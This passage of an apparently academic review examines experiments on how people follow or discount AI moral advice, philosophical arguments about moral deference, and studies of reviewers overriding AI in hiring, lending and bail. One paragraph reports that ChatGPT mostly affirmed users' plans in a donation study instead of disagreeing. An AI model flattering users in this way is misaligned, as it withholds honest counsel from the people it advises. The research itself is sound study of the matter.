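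However, the final piece of advice was sensible, and it raised the useless version's quality rating from −33.4 to 0.6. The study therefore shows that people will take reasonable-looking advice from a source with a bad record, but not that they would have followed the advice about dancing. Landes and colleagues also used only two dilemmas, which they chose partly because advice labelled as ChatGPT's had shifted answers to them in the first study. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much moral advice moves people in general, although the comparison between the two versions is still fair.

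Participants rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy when it gave selfish advice, but that advice changed their answers more, by 22.2 points on average compared with 14.8 for altruistic advice. This may be because people started closer to the altruistic end and had more room to move toward the selfish end.

### Advice without reasons

In the third study, 663 people talked to the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice on the original dilemma. One group read the same passages as before, which gave plausible reasons. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the passage equally long. The third group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

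The recommendation alone moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish choice. The published averages imply that good reasons moved them about ten points, but the difference between these two groups was not significant. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, towards the altruistic choice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it.

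Participants rated the advice with good reasons as better justified than the bare recommendation, and said that it made them rethink their answer more. But their answers did not reflect either difference.

No group answered twice without any advice, so some of the shift after the bare recommendation may reflect second thoughts people would have had anyway. The comparison between the bare recommendation and the one with absurd reasons is more reliable, because both groups answered twice and moved in opposite directions. It shows at least that absurd reasons stopped the recommendation from moving people's answers toward it.

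### Is this deference?

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, not because one sees the reasons for it. Landes and colleagues reasoned that people who defer should give more weight to an adviser who seems credible, and that a bare recommendation should move them about as much as a reasoned one. Their first two studies did not find the first pattern, but their third found the second. They conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, checking it for obvious faults and going along with it when it "seems good enough".

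If people follow moral advice from a machine they say they distrust, this is an unusual kind of deference. People normally defer to a doctor because of what they believe about doctors. Someone who goes along with a chatbot that has just given absurd advice is hardly treating it as an authority.

The third study's result also has a less worrying explanation. Everybody already knew the main reason to sell the laptop online, the extra $100, and the restated dilemma mentioned it again. The passage with good reasons added that the money could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. If people found those points weak, the longer argument would persuade them no more than the bare recommendation, even if they weighed the reasons carefully. People may also have moved the slider because researchers testing a chatbot had asked them the same question twice. A stronger test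 would use a dilemma in which the adviser can raise an important consideration that readers have overlooked.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether giving reasons makes AI advice more persuasive. Landes and colleagues cite *Justification optional*, a 2026 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in which a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive. But *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that justification mattered a good deal. Its 165 participants in Russia judged 18 variants of the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from a supposed AI, from the same AI with a sentence or two of philosophical justification, or from six actors who posed as fellow participants on a video call and all gave the same answer. In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers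 went against what people usually say.

On the researchers' measure, people conformed more to the AI that explained its answers than to the one that did not (d = 0.80), and about as much as to the six people. In interviews afterwards, people who had heard unexplained answers tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained. The result may differ from the British one because the AI gave a different kind of advice. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is a bit selfish, but nobody would mistake that suggestion for a malfunction. An unexplained answer that offends ordinary morality does look like a malfunction, and a justification could make it look deliberate. That would fit the idea that people check advice for obvious faults before accepting it.

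The Russian study is hard to rely on, however. It had only about 41 people in each group, and its paper defines conformity inconsistently, first as agreeing with the unusual answers and elsewhere as being close to the answers of the control group, which had heard no advice. The second definition would reverse the result. The paper also describes the scripted answers as rule-based, but one of its sample justifications recommends an option because it "preserves more lives". It also doesn't report whether the unexplained answers changed people's responses at all compared with the control group.

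The study's evidence is clearer on whether people agree out of politeness. Participants answered aloud and then in writing. Among those who had heard the six people, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent for the AI that did not. Participants were apparently willing to pretend to agree with other people but felt no need to do so with an AI. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain any change an AI does make to what someone says about a moral question.

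### Advisers with bad credentials

Earlier work found that people follow moral advisers they have reason to doubt. In *Zombies in the Loop*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked Americans to choose between a friend and a stranger. Participants played a recruiter with one job to fill, a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or an official deciding who would get the next place on a list for donated kidneys. An algorithm or a human adviser told them that favouring the friend was or was not ethically acceptable. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with choosing the stranger.

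In the first of three experiments, with 633 people, the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm modelled on the judgements of impartial people. Advice that approved of favouring the friend moved answers towards the friend by about 13 points when it came from the algorithm and 16 points when it came from the person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, participants followed the algorithm's advice even after learning that nobody knew what it was based on. In the third, they disregarded advice from a convicted criminal but were still influenced by an algorithm trained to imitate convicted criminals.

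Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much because participants followed its advice. Their experiments are clearer evidence of influence than of trust. In the later British studies, people followed an adviser they had rated as poor, which makes the inference from behaviour to trust doubtful. Participants may also have paid little attention to where the algorithm's judgements came from, since a sentence about training data is easier to forget by the time of the decision than a vivid figure like a human convict.

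The same team next tested ChatGPT in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). ChatGPT had given conflicting answers on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants read one of these answers and leaned towards the view it supported, but most denied that it had influenced them. Landes and colleagues found much the same in their third study, where participants largely reported that the chatbot had not affected their answers.

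Many of these denials may be true. If advice changes the minds of 20 readers in 100, the average judgement will shift noticeably, but the other 80 will be right to say that they would have reached the same view alone. To show that people misjudge the influence on themselves, researchers would need to identify those who changed their minds, for instance by recording a first answer, and then ask them whether the advice influenced them. Still, the denials mean that a reviewer's claim to have decided independently is weak evidence that the AI played no part.

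### Liked but not followed

High ratings of advice predict its influence no better than low ratings do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people in which real money was at stake. Some participants had to decide how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before making a final decision, some of them discussed it in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no adviser. The researchers assured everyone that they would not be deceived about whom they were talking to.

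People rated ChatGPT as much more rational (d = 0.98), trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. This reverses the usual preference for human advisers on moral questions, probably because the humans put in so little work. They wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT, and less often gave facts about the charity or reasons for their recommendations. They were also ordinary participants, not philosophers or newspaper columnists. More than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human, but excluding those people hardly changed the results.

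The ratings made no detectable difference to generosity. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no adviser, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. However, the experiment can't rule out that ChatGPT reduced giving by as much as £10. Comparing averages would also miss any influence that raised some people's donations and lowered others'.

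A likely reason is that ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended similar amounts, so their effects couldn't differ much even if one argued far better. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the donation decision itself, with no user to advise, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, however, it accommodated the user. The researchers coded 87 per cent of ChatGPT's conversations as affirming what the user was doing, compared with 47 per cent of the humans'. Participants noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with them, and the more an adviser agreed, the less manipulative they found that adviser.

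The direction of the advice helps reconcile the two sets of results. Landes and colleagues fixed it in advance, so half of the participants in their second study read an argument for the selfish choice regardless of their initial answer. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT could adapt its advice to the user, and advice that matches a person's plan gives them no reason to change it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can resist an AI's moral advice, because ChatGPT seldom disagreed with them.

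### When the verdict suits the reader

Agreement also affects what people say about AI verdicts. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three online experiments with 804 people, who were told about an AI that looks for unusual patterns in officials' decisions. The AI flagged either conduct that liberals tend to object to, such as a loan manager rejecting same-sex couples unusually often, or conduct that conservatives tend to object to, such as a judge ruling against polluting companies unusually often. Participants said whether they trusted the AI, whether it was fair and whether the official should face consequences.

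People were more willing to act on the AI's verdict when it suited their politics, even after Liu and Moore adjusted for participants' general attitudes to AI. In the last experiment, people who viewed AI's benefits favourably trusted this AI more and thought it fairer, but they were no more willing to see the official suspended during an investigation. Support for the cause at stake, whether gay rights or the environment, predicted both trust and willingness to suspend.

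These answers were all stated opinions about imaginary officials. Some of the apparent bias may also be unrelated to machines. Someone who thinks judges should be hard on polluters will see less reason to investigate a judge who is, whether an AI or a human auditor flags the judge. Liu and Moore did not include a human auditor for comparison. They had expected the effect to be stronger among conservatives, but in the first two experiments it was stronger among liberals, who also outnumbered conservatives in every sample.

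People's opinion of an AI can also depend on whether they have a use for it. In the Karlsruhe experiments described in Hüholt's dissertation, Germans and Americans were more likely to delegate a choice between two charitable donations to an AI than to another person. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports that 29.7 per cent of people delegated the choice to the AI when the donation was real, against 25.9 per cent when it was hypothetical. People delegated to a human less often when the donation was real (15.9 per cent) than when it was hypothetical (20.7 per cent).

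All participants then rated how well an AI can make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to an AI gave it an average of 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was not. Those who could delegate only to a person gave it 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so prior beliefs can't explain the difference. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into a higher opinion of the AI to justify giving it a decision they find burdensome.

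The effect is small (d = 0.17), and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. But it means that people's decisions can affect their ratings, as well as the reverse. In the first Karlsruhe experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would decide better, while hardly anyone said this about a human delegate. Some of those who said this about the AI may have believed it before they delegated, while others may have adopted the belief to justify delegating.

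### What ratings can predict

People's stated preferences predict which adviser they will pick better than how they will treat the advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) describes three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional, with money at stake. When participants could choose an adviser, most chose the professional. Yet people who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often and were more satisfied with them. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when people could track how their investments were doing. Stated preferences are an imperfect guide even to the choice of adviser, as the delegation in Karlsruhe shows.

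Most of the moral experiments also compare groups, which limits what we can conclude from them about individuals. In the first British study, on average, people rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but his advice moved them no further. The individuals who distrusted ChatGPT most could still have been the ones its advice moved least. Holbrook and colleagues found some evidence of such a link for factual advice, as people who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often when identifying targets.

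The most direct test is to ask people which adviser they prefer and then measure how much they use the advice. City St George's, University of London, reported in November 2026 that in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, preferring human advice did not reduce the AI's influence. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice*, describes the design of two such experiments, with 138 and 578 people. After stating their preference, participants played an investment game with financial incentives and received AI or human advice over 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other.

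Investment advice differs from moral advice because a player who dislikes machines can still see that a forecast might be worth money, whereas someone who thinks a machine has no standing to judge a moral question has a reason to ignore its advice entirely. The closest thing to a test of this is Tossell and colleagues' study of military cadets. Many of the cadets distrusted their robot adviser's morals, yet its advice changed as many answers as a human's did. The study did not report whether the cadets who voiced that distrust were the ones who kept their original answers.

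## Is it a mistake to discount a moral judgement because a machine made it?

When a reviewer overrules an AI on a moral question, no test can show who was right. Counting again will settle a dispute over the number of people in a photograph, and a biopsy will usually settle a disputed cancer diagnosis, though it takes longer. Suppose a donated liver matches two patients. Daniel is 34 and has waited six months. Ruth is 61 and has waited two years. An AI recommends Daniel because it puts his chance of surviving five years with the liver at 85 per cent and Ruth's at 70, and it gives survival priority over waiting time. The surgeon who reviews the recommendation chooses Ruth.

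Records of past transplants can show whether the two percentages were about right, but not whether survival should come before waiting time. Anyone who calls the surgeon's override a mistake therefore needs a standard for judging whether moral verdicts are correct.

### What would count as a moral error

There are several candidates, and they would find fault with the surgeon in different circumstances.

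| Standard | Choosing Ruth is an error if... |
|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Daniel would have lived longer with the liver than Ruth does |
| Expert agreement | most specialists in transplant ethics would choose Daniel |
| Public agreement | a large majority of the public would choose Daniel |
| The reviewer's own principles | the surgeon puts survival first in similar cases |
| Fair procedure | the surgeon broke the agreed rules, for example to help a friend |

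A biopsy can check a diagnosis, and the closest equivalent for a decision about who gets a liver is patient outcomes. Nobody learns how the patient who was passed over would have done with that liver, but averages over many transplants can partly make up for that. The bigger problem is that counting years of life assumes that the best total outcome is the right goal, and a surgeon who gives weight to waiting time rejects that assumption.

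To rely on expert agreement, people need a way to identify experts. But checking an adviser's moral record requires recognising right answers, and someone who can do that may not need the adviser. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, thinks this problem is less serious than it looks. People can test an adviser on questions they can judge and then trust it on harder ones, and most of us believe physicists without checking their records. Cholbi raises a deeper difficulty, arguing that what makes someone a moral expert depends on which moral theory one accepts. If so, a utilitarian and a believer in strict rules might appoint different panels to judge the surgeon.

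Researchers usually test the moral abilities of AI by measuring its agreement with people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that there is no neutral way to combine the views of people who reasonably disagree, and that the combined view may contradict itself. Suppose a third patient, Priya, also matches the liver. One third of the public ranks the patients Daniel, Ruth, Priya; another third, Ruth, Priya, Daniel; and the rest, Priya, Daniel, Ruth. Two-thirds then prefer Daniel to Ruth, two-thirds Ruth to Priya, and two-thirds Priya to Daniel. Whichever patient the surgeon chooses, a majority will prefer some other patient to that one.

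Even a clear majority can be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

We can check whether someone's judgements are consistent without knowing the right answer. If the surgeon puts survival first on Monday and waiting time first on Tuesday, and the cases don't differ in any way that matters, she has made an error somewhere. But a surgeon who always refused livers to members of one religion would pass this test. Requiring a fair procedure would rule out that bias, and bribery too, but a fair procedure can still produce a terrible result. An honest lottery might pass over a patient who will die tomorrow in favour of one who can wait a year.

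Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging most decisions by whether the decision-maker is reasonable, rather than by whether they match a single right answer. A reasonable decision-maker stays within an acceptable range of verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. On this view, the surgeon may choose either Ruth or Daniel, as long as she would do the same in similar cases and does not choose based on who has more followers on social media.

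This seems the best of the standards, but it makes over-reliance and under-reliance much harder to count. A researcher can score the surgeon's response as wrong if a verdict is plainly unreasonable, if she is inconsistent or if she misses a factual error, but not in the many cases where reasonable people would disagree. The standard still lets a researcher test for bias without deciding who should get the liver. If the surgeon accepts a written recommendation from a colleague and rejects the same text from an AI, she needs to name a relevant difference between the two.

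### Taking a moral view on trust

Philosophers have long argued over whether people should take moral views from anyone else. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. Few people see anything wrong with following the map, but relying on the moral app seems wrong to many, including Howell, even if its answers are reliable. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this as a difficulty for people who believe in objective moral facts, because if such facts exist, consulting an expert about them should seem no odder than consulting one about geography.

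Hills argues that deference can supply knowledge but not understanding. Her best-known example, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is Eleanor, who enjoys meat, begins to have doubts and simply accepts a reliable friend's word that eating it is wrong. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong without grasping why. *Moral Testimony* (2013) treats moral understanding as a set of abilities, including explaining a moral judgement in one's own words and working out what the same reasons imply in a similar case. People develop these abilities through practice. Hills also thinks that someone who gives customers the right change only because a friend said to acts rightly but deserves no moral credit, since the reasons that make the act right played no part in the choice.

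Howell argues that a lack of understanding can't fully explain what seems wrong with relying on a machine for moral beliefs. His character Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad. With the answer, he can explain everything that follows from it, yet he still seems to lack something. Howell argues that a virtue such as generosity ties a person's beliefs to feelings and motives, and a belief taken from an app doesn't engage them. Hills replies that people can also form a moral belief by intuition and not care much about it, and that trusting a reliable adviser might even be a first step towards virtue.

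Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral deference is special. She describes a man who sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether to save the child at the cost of an expensive suit. She argues that this disturbs us because he needed to ask, whereas Eleanor's case troubles us because the ethics of eating meat is so controversial. Everyday moral advice seems harmless by comparison. For example, a couple may wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They know their own interests could bias them, so they trust a friend's judgement, just as a doctor might ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray.

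A reviewer's work is closer to Sliwa's examples than to Eleanor's, because a reviewer may also be biased or inexperienced. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of the unease: moral advisers usually seem no better placed to know the answer than the people they advise. If that is right, people should feel less uneasy about deferring to an adviser with demonstrably better judgement, whether human or machine.

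Even if Hills and Howell are right, their arguments give the surgeon little reason to trust an AI less than a colleague, because they object to deferring to a friend or a priest as well as to an app. Howell thinks the fault lies in the person who needs to defer, and concedes that it might almost always be right to defer when the alternative is a serious risk of acting wrongly. Hills accepts that some people would do better to follow a good adviser than to rely on their own judgement, and she has no objection to advice that people assess critically. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues, against her earlier work, that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad.

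*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticizes Hills's account for failing to explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. This criticism might count against an AI's judgement in particular, but most surgeons have never waited for a liver transplant either, so it would be a reason to listen to patients more than a reason to prefer the surgeon's colleague to the AI.

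Howell's distinction between kinds of deference shows which parts of the AI's recommendation the surgeon should be wary of taking on trust. Accepting the survival estimates is empirical deference, which he finds unproblematic in most cases. If the hospital has already decided how to balance survival and waiting time, letting the AI apply that policy resembles derivative deference, in which an adviser works out what a person's existing values imply. He finds this somewhat troubling, especially if the person can't tell how the adviser reached the answer. He is most troubled by foundational deference, which here would mean putting survival first because the AI does.

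### A decision-maker who can answer for it

Ruth may be owed more than a sound decision. If the surgeon gives the liver to Daniel, Ruth might want to ask why, argue back and know that someone will take responsibility. Snoswell and colleagues note that when people disagree about what is right, they show each other respect by justifying themselves. A justification shows respect only if it gives the real reasons. None of the 69 papers they surveyed tested whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict. People also invent reasons after the fact, but an inquiry can question a surgeon, and she can lose her job.

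Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. A program that predicted every jury's verdict perfectly still couldn't replace trials, because defendants are entitled to a hearing. Likewise, if Ruth is entitled to a decision by a person who can answer for it, a more accurate machine doesn't give her one. The workers who paid for a human with discretion may have wanted something similar.

But the objection is about who should decide, so it gives the surgeon no reason to find the argument for Daniel weaker because an AI wrote it. If she has the abilities that Hills describes, she can explain the argument to Ruth in her own words and say how it would apply to another patient. She can then answer for the decision herself, unlike a surgeon who signs a recommendation without understanding it, even if a colleague wrote it.

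### What the source reveals about other cases

A written argument doesn't show what its author missed. Suppose a nurse's note, deep in Ruth's file, records that the hospital's mistake kept her from getting a liver earlier. A recommendation from someone who never saw the note could read just as well as one from someone who weighed it. The source matters here because some authors are more likely than others to miss such details.

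Kilov and colleagues tested this ability in two experiments. In the first, 590 people compared answers from six LLMs with answers from lay people to short moral scenarios taken from earlier research. The researchers picked the best human answer to each scenario. None of the models did significantly worse than the humans on any of five measures, which included spotting the morally important features and recognising what further information would help. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that hid the important features among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than humans at finding them. The first experiment's models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer systems have since overtaken, so these results may be out of date. They still show that a model's good answers to neatly presented cases are weak evidence of how well it will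 handle messier ones.

A single answer also hides the kind of inconsistency that Oh and Demberg found. Some models gave opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open response, according to UAB Reporter's (2026) description of a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities.

The source can therefore be useful evidence even when two texts are identical. If the surgeon's colleague overlooks an important fact in two files out of 100 and the AI does so in ten, she should doubt the AI's conclusion more until she has read the file herself, and the reverse if the colleague has the worse record. Any discount should depend on these error rates and apply only to what the argument may have left out, not to what it contains.

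Landes and colleagues, whose experiments found that people follow AI moral advice despite distrusting it, think deference to an LLM is especially inappropriate because the model produces text from statistical patterns without any concern for truth. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly trust it because it is reliable. It is hard to show that an LLM's moral verdicts are reliable, because there is so little to check them against. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues more moderately that an AI's output should be one reason to weigh among others, even in fields where AI is more accurate than human experts, and should not replace a person's own judgement.

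### How strong is the evidence of bias?

The best evidence of bias is that people rate identical advice lower when they think it comes from a machine. A lower rating of an adviser may be reasonable, since the source helps predict the quality of the adviser's next answer, but a lower rating of a text that the reader has in full is harder to justify. The drop of about seven percentage points that Meincke and colleagues found when they added source labels is therefore better evidence of bias than answers to any general question about trust, even if part of the drop reflects respect for the ethicist's credentials.

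In Bigman and Gray's studies, people still objected to machines making moral decisions when the outcomes were good. This is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because anyone who thinks a person should make such decisions will think so whatever the result.

Aharoni and colleagues' readers did not suspect a machine without being prompted, which counts against the claim that AI moral arguments are obviously hollow. But two sources can produce equally good texts without being equally reliable. If two students hand in the same correct answer and one of them guessed, a teacher needs to know which one in order to predict their next results.

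### Authority, testimony and reasons

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish three responses to a machine. A person can refuse to let it decide, give its judgement less weight than its track record warrants, or underrate the reasons it gives.

The surgeon might believe that no machine should ever decide who gets a liver. She could still read the AI's recommendation, check it against both files, find it sound and give the liver to Daniel on her own authority. There would be nothing wrong with her review, even though she refused to give the machine authority. Whether or not she is right about how hospitals should work, her belief wouldn't have stopped her from using good advice.

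Many people seem to judge an AI adviser's reasons separately from its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the United States and Britain compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. The advisers were tailored to each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. One recommended the option that those values favoured, but for other reasons. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option, and the third matched both. When asked whom they would consult, participants most often chose the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite option, in 40 per cent of cases. For hypothetical new tasks, they rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf. The study had no human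 advisers, so some of the reluctance to let an AI act for them may be reluctance to delegate to anyone.

Discounting testimony is different. Suppose the AI and a colleague have equally good records on cases like this one, and each recommends Daniel without giving reasons. If the surgeon treats the colleague's recommendation as strong evidence and the AI's as almost worthless, she is ignoring good evidence and failing to review the case properly. She would be right to give the AI less weight if its record were worse. The hospital can measure that record for survival estimates. The surgeon has less evidence of how well the AI chooses between survival and waiting time, mainly whether it treats similar patients alike and whether it has missed things before.

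If the AI sets out its whole argument and the surgeon finds it weak, though the same words from a colleague would have convinced her, she has misjudged its reasons. A poor record doesn't excuse this, because she can check the argument herself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, give the example of a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has botched the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake, even though the joke had no authority. The surgeon would make the same kind of error in the other direction if she accepted a bad argument for Daniel because it came from a machine that seemed objective.

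## Do human reviewers correct AI recommendations in hiring, lending and bail?

Studies of hiring, lending and bail can partly show whether reviewers override an AI when they should, because some decisions have outcomes that can be checked. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a court learns whether a released defendant came back. No such check can show whether a surgeon was right to put waiting time before survival. Many of the participants in these studies, including bankers, personnel managers, judges and child-welfare workers, are also closer to real overseers than the people who read moral dilemmas in other studies.

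### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

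Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Reviewers earned more if the person they hired did more sums or the person they lent to repaid more. Those with an AI saw its grades for each applicant, both overall and for individual characteristics. The researchers told them whether relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

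The warning made no detectable difference. Reviewers were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted they would follow the fair one more often. Reviewers also rated the two AIs as equally fair.

The Commission has published two compatible summaries of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes how little reviewers followed either AI, reporting that they "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) compares the two AIs and reports that reviewers were just as likely to follow the one programmed for fairness as the one that was not. The full report supports both summaries. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That figure may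 overstate the AI's influence, because reviewers would have picked some of the higher-graded applicants without any advice.

Ignoring the advice cost them money. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 points for every 100 they lent, about the same as bankers with no AI, and would have got back 120 by always following it. Personnel managers with the generic AI hired people who did 60 sums on average, while the people it recommended did 65. Always following the fair AI would have helped less, raising the average from 107 points to 115 in banking and from 60 sums to 61 in hiring. These figures probably overstate the benefit of following the AIs, because the researchers trained them on the same applicants that the AIs later graded. However, the professionals did no better than chance without an AI, so they had little to lose by following one.

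Weak advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Without an AI, reviewers favoured women overall. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, reports that this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one. The detailed analysis in the full report is more cautious, finding that both AIs reduced the bias against men and that the generic AI produced a bias against women among male reviewers.

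The generic AI also made reviewers less likely to choose Italians. This effect was larger among Italian reviewers, who had shown no bias against Italians without an AI. The fair AI did not use nationality in its calculations, but it left German reviewers' bias against Italians unchanged because they could still see each applicant's nationality.

### When candidates are equally good

An American experiment found much stronger compliance. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers made these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so participants who rejected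 that candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants made their first choice without an AI. They then saw three sets of simulated recommendations: neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates at the rate real language models had in the researchers' tests, or favoured the other group at that rate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the AI and the participants each favoured White candidates.

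| AI's recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
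| Severe bias against them | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

When the AI's advice was neutral or moderately biased, people's choices matched it so closely that the differences could be due to chance. People resisted severely biased advice somewhat, but still favoured the same group as the AI in roughly 85 to 90 per cent of rounds. Favouring White candidates meant giving them two of the three interview places in a round, so these percentages are not their share of interviews.

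Rating the AI's recommendations as poor did little to stop people from being influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, people who rated them as poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour those candidates than they were without an AI. Similarly, people in the British experiments followed moral advice from a chatbot they had rated as useless.

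Following the AI was easier to justify than it may seem, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. Participants had no strong reason to prefer any of them and could let the AI's recommendation decide with no apparent downside. Each participant also saw only one round of moderately biased advice, which is too few to reveal a pattern. A recruiter who approves hundreds of recommendations would have a better chance of noticing the bias, but only by looking at them together. The experiment shows how easily an AI's bias can get past a reviewer who judges one case at a time, but not that people would accept a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended one.

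The equal qualifications may also help explain why these participants followed the AI so much more than the European professionals did. The Europeans chose between applicants who differed in income, education and age, and most had firm views on which of these mattered, which they had just written down. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the participants' experience, the payment and the time limit, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

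Neither experiment gave reviewers much chance to improve on the AI. The European researchers deliberately limited their AIs to the information that reviewers would see, so reviewers could weigh the facts differently but had none to add. Real managers usually know things that a hiring system does not, but they may use that knowledge badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode hiring recommendations more often ended up with worse hires.

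### How to score a judge's overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Each judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and of being rearrested, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of these two outcomes, which Angelova and colleagues call misconduct.

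Scoring the judges' overrides is hard for two reasons. One is that a judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, without disagreeing about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues deal with this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them go on to commit misconduct, a rate of 20 per cent. The comparison is with the 80 defendants to whom the algorithm gave the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 17.5 per cent. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

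judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate = 20 − 17.5 = 2.5 percentage points

A positive number means the judge's choices reduced accuracy. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order scores zero.

The other difficulty is that the judge detained some of the algorithm's 80 defendants, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Looking only at the defendants who were released would be misleading, because judges may have detained the riskiest of those with the same score.

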